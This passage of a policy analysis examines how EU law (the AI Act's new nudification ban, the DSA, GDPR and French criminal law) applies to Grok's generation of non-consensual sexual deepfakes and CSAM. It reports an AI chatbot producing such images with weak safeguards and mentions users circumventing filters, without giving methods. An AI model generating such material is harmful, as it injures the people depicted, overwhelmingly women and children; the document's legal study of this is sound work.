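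The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel provision covers CSAM. A company may not offer such a system in the EU if:

- the system's intended purpose is to make this material; or
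- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

The second condition is the relevant one for a general chatbot such as Grok. Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering requests and finished images, detecting abuse and letting people report it. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, a standard that a paywall alone would be unlikely to meet. If users find a way around the safeguards, the company must make reasonable corrections.

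After January, Grok's maker cannot plausibly call such misuse unforeseeable. It is harder to say whether its safeguards are adequate. Its three competitors did much better in Reuters' January test, which suggests that Grok was behind the state of the art then. But Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that people can also get around the blocks at OpenAI and Google, so a regulator could not reasonably demand a perfect filter from Grok.

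Companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems. The AI Office therefore cannot apply the new ban to the January surge, and the published tests of Grok all predate the ban. To bring a case, the office would need evidence of what Grok produces now.

### Why most of the bikini pictures fall outside the ban

The ban would not have covered most of what the @grok account posted in January. Recital 12 limits "intimate parts" to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and excludes partly nude pictures in which these remain hidden. The ban therefore doesn't cover an ordinary bikini picture, even if it is humiliating and made without consent. It might cover the picture of a transparent bikini that CBS News obtained from Grok.

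The AI Act is therefore stronger than the DSA case on the explicit images that people made on standalone Grok, including those they never published. The DSA case does reach the bikini pictures on X, which made up much of the surge.

The ban also does little about individual users. It prohibits "deployers" from using a system to make this material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone at home who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photograph would not break the AI Act, though they might break national criminal law.

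The part of the ban that concerns adults does not cover fictional people, so Musk's plan in January to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary people in the US would not automatically be illegal in the EU. However, Grok would have to tell an invented face from a real one, which is difficult when a user uploads a photograph and says the person in it is fictional.

### How the Grok affair shaped the ban

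The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. The original proposal did not include the ban, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The surge in Grok's images began about six weeks after the proposal.

By late February, Ireland was asking the other member states to add a ban, with "careful and appropriate drafting" to avoid unintended consequences, according to a Council of the European Union document. In March, the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament both included a ban in their negotiating positions. The Parliament wanted an exception for systems with effective safety measures, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

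The two sides reached a deal on 7 May, which the European Commission welcomed in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), and the law entered into force on 27 July.

The timing strongly suggests that Grok helped put the ban into the law, but Grok was not the only reason. Köver writes that nudifier apps had been spreading for years and that members of the European Parliament started the initiative, while Grok brought the largest wave of public attention. The affair probably also influenced the ban's scope. A rule limited to apps designed to undress people would have missed Grok, which has many other uses. The final text does not name Grok, but it also covers general systems with poor safeguards.

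### Who would enforce the ban against Grok

Under Article 75(1) of the AI Act, the AI Office almost certainly supervises Grok. The Office alone supervises AI systems built into a very large platform, which covers Grok on X. It also supervises systems developed by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are based on, which covers the standalone app. Köver writes that national authorities, such as Germany's Federal Network Agency, enforce the Act's prohibitions, with the AI Office coordinating, and this is true for most nudifier apps.

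Grok's makers benefit little from gaps in national enforcement, because the AI Office can also act. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on Grok, and the office must reply within four months. The office can also investigate on its own initiative, inspect premises, and ultimately restrict a system or withdraw it from the market.

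For AI inside a very large platform, recital 32 makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit duties the "first point of entry". The AI Office keeps its own powers, but this makes the slow DSA case more important. The recital also lets the Commission use information from one regime to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the Commission's DSA staff obtain logs from X showing that Grok still makes explicit images, the AI Office may have to request them again.

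### The Irish data protection inquiry

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. This includes recognisable photographs, so altering one can break the GDPR even if the person remains clothed. The GDPR therefore applies to the bikini pictures that the AI Act leaves out.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is X's lead privacy regulator in the EU, opened an inquiry in February 2026. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) quotes its purpose, which is to determine whether X Internet Unlimited Company complied with its duties, including those in:

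- **Article 5**, the basic principles, such as fairness;
- **Article 6**, which requires a legal basis for using the data, such as consent;
- **Article 25**, which requires privacy protection in a product's design and default settings;
- **Article 35**, which requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk to people.

X may have particular trouble with Article 25 of the GDPR because it switched on the edit button by default. Article 35 of the GDPR resembles the DSA's duty to assess a risky feature before launch, so one missing document could put X in breach of both laws. The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 or 6 of the GDPR is the 4% shown in the table, while the maximum for Article 25 or 35 is 2%.

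Privacy International, a campaign group, describes the inquiry as an investigation of xAI, but the purpose it quotes names only X's Irish company, so it is unclear whether the inquiry covers standalone Grok. The Irish regulator's list omits Article 9, which protects sensitive information such as data about a person's sex life. Italy's data protection authority said in December 2025 that deepfakes must satisfy a condition in that article as well as Article 6. The Irish regulator could still add Article 9, because it used the word "including".

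The regulator does not appear to have announced a decision on the images. In November it asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people gathered by Grok Bot, X's AI agent. X confirmed it had suspended this training, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. That is a separate matter, but it shows that X sometimes changes course without a formal decision.

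The GDPR also offers victims a fairly direct route to compensation. Anyone who suffers damage, including distress, from a breach of the regulation can sue the company responsible for the data, whether or not they use X. They would still have to prove the breach and their damage. An Irish decision against X would make this easier.

### The Paris criminal investigation

French prosecutors began investigating X in January 2025 over suspected manipulation of its algorithms. A year later, they added Grok's deepfakes to the case after two members of parliament complained about them, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. The site reports that the offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine.

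On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's French offices in the presence of Europol, the EU's police agency. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and summoned X employees to appear the same week. By then the suspected offences included complicity in possessing and spreading CSAM, sexual deepfakes and denial of crimes against humanity, according to JURIST's *France prosecutors search platform X offices for alleged cybercrimes* (2026).

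Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026) reported that Musk did not attend and that the prosecutors said they had "taken note" of his absence. On 6 May they asked investigating judges to take over the case. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that they want the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp., xAI and its holding company under formal investigation. If any of them ignores a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that places them under formal investigation anyway. Formal investigation can lead to a trial but is not a finding of guilt.

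The prosecutors also told American authorities that the deepfake controversy may have been "deliberately orchestrated" to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing, according to Fortune (2026). X announced record engagement during the surge, and SpaceX bought xAI a month later. The company may have benefited from the attention, but this doesn't show that anyone planned it. The US Justice Department refused to help the French investigation, Fortune reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. Musk had called the investigation "politically motivated" in July 2025, before it covered Grok's images.

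The Paris case is harder to prove than the Commission's, because complicity in a crime generally requires a person to have knowingly helped, while negligence is enough for a fine under the DSA. The internal warnings about illegal images that The Washington Post's sources described could therefore matter in both cases. Unlike the Commission, the French courts can convict individuals and award damages to victims who join the proceedings.

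### The directive on violence against women

The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women and domestic violence deals mainly with the people who publish sexual deepfakes. Each country must write the directive's minimum rules into its own law by 14 June 2027.

Countries must make it a crime to produce or alter material so that a person appears to engage in sexually explicit activities, and then to make it public online without that person's consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison. Making the image is not enough, so the offence does not cover a deepfake that someone keeps in the Grok app. It also does not cover an ordinary bikini picture. Countries may go further, so whether making a sexual deepfake of an adult is itself a crime will still depend on national law. Producing CSAM is already a crime throughout the EU.

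It is also unclear who counts as the publisher when a user requests an image and the @grok account posts it. A court could reasonably hold the user responsible, since anyone who tagged @grok in a public thread knew the answer would be public. Prosecuting the company would depend on national rules about complicity and corporate liability.

Police can investigate users under existing laws. Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images by early March 2026, about half of which concerned CSAM. That is a large number for a national police force but tiny compared with the millions of images, which is one reason to regulate the tool as well.

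### New rules or firmer enforcement

In December 2026 Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed another ban or should first enforce the laws it had. She argues that Grok's safeguards "were not missing by accident" and that the company removed them or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. A company that ignores existing law for such reasons may well ignore a new ban too.

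She is largely right about Grok on X. The new ban would have missed most of the January pictures, so prompt enforcement of the DSA would have done more against them.

Her argument is weaker for services other than the largest platforms. The DSA's strictest duties do not apply to a small nudifier website and may not apply to standalone Grok. In its 2026 review of the AI Act, the Commission found a potential gap for systems that generate intimate images or CSAM.

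Lawmakers wanted to close that gap by regulating the generator itself. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) that nudification apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". A rule on the generator can prevent harm before an image exists, and it applies to services of any size. McNamara also called the rule an "outright ban", but that is an exaggeration for general chatbots, which remain legal if their safeguards are adequate.

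The ban's first days illustrate Vergnolle's point about enforcement. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but operators who hide their identity or work from outside the EU will be hard to fine. Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading. All three run very large platforms, so the DSA can help enforce the ban by making the apps harder to find.

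The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes the prohibitions as "purported to address real harms" and criticises the law that contains them for postponing important safeguards. The main duties for many high-risk AI systems now apply from December 2027, a year after the nudification ban took effect.

Anyone can download, run and modify open models such as Stable Diffusion. According to Köver, AlgorithmWatch warns against making their developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others, because this could paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. The DSA offers no real alternative, since it can apply to a platform that spreads an open model's images but not to the developer who released the model.

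The final text addresses much of this concern. It covers only material that a system can produce without significant technical modification, and Köver explains that someone who removes a model's safeguards becomes responsible for the modified version. But the law does not define "significant", so a regulator might still blame the original developer if a user can disable a filter by changing one line of code. The company behind Grok cannot blame someone else's modifications, because it runs the image generator on its own service and can change the safeguards itself.
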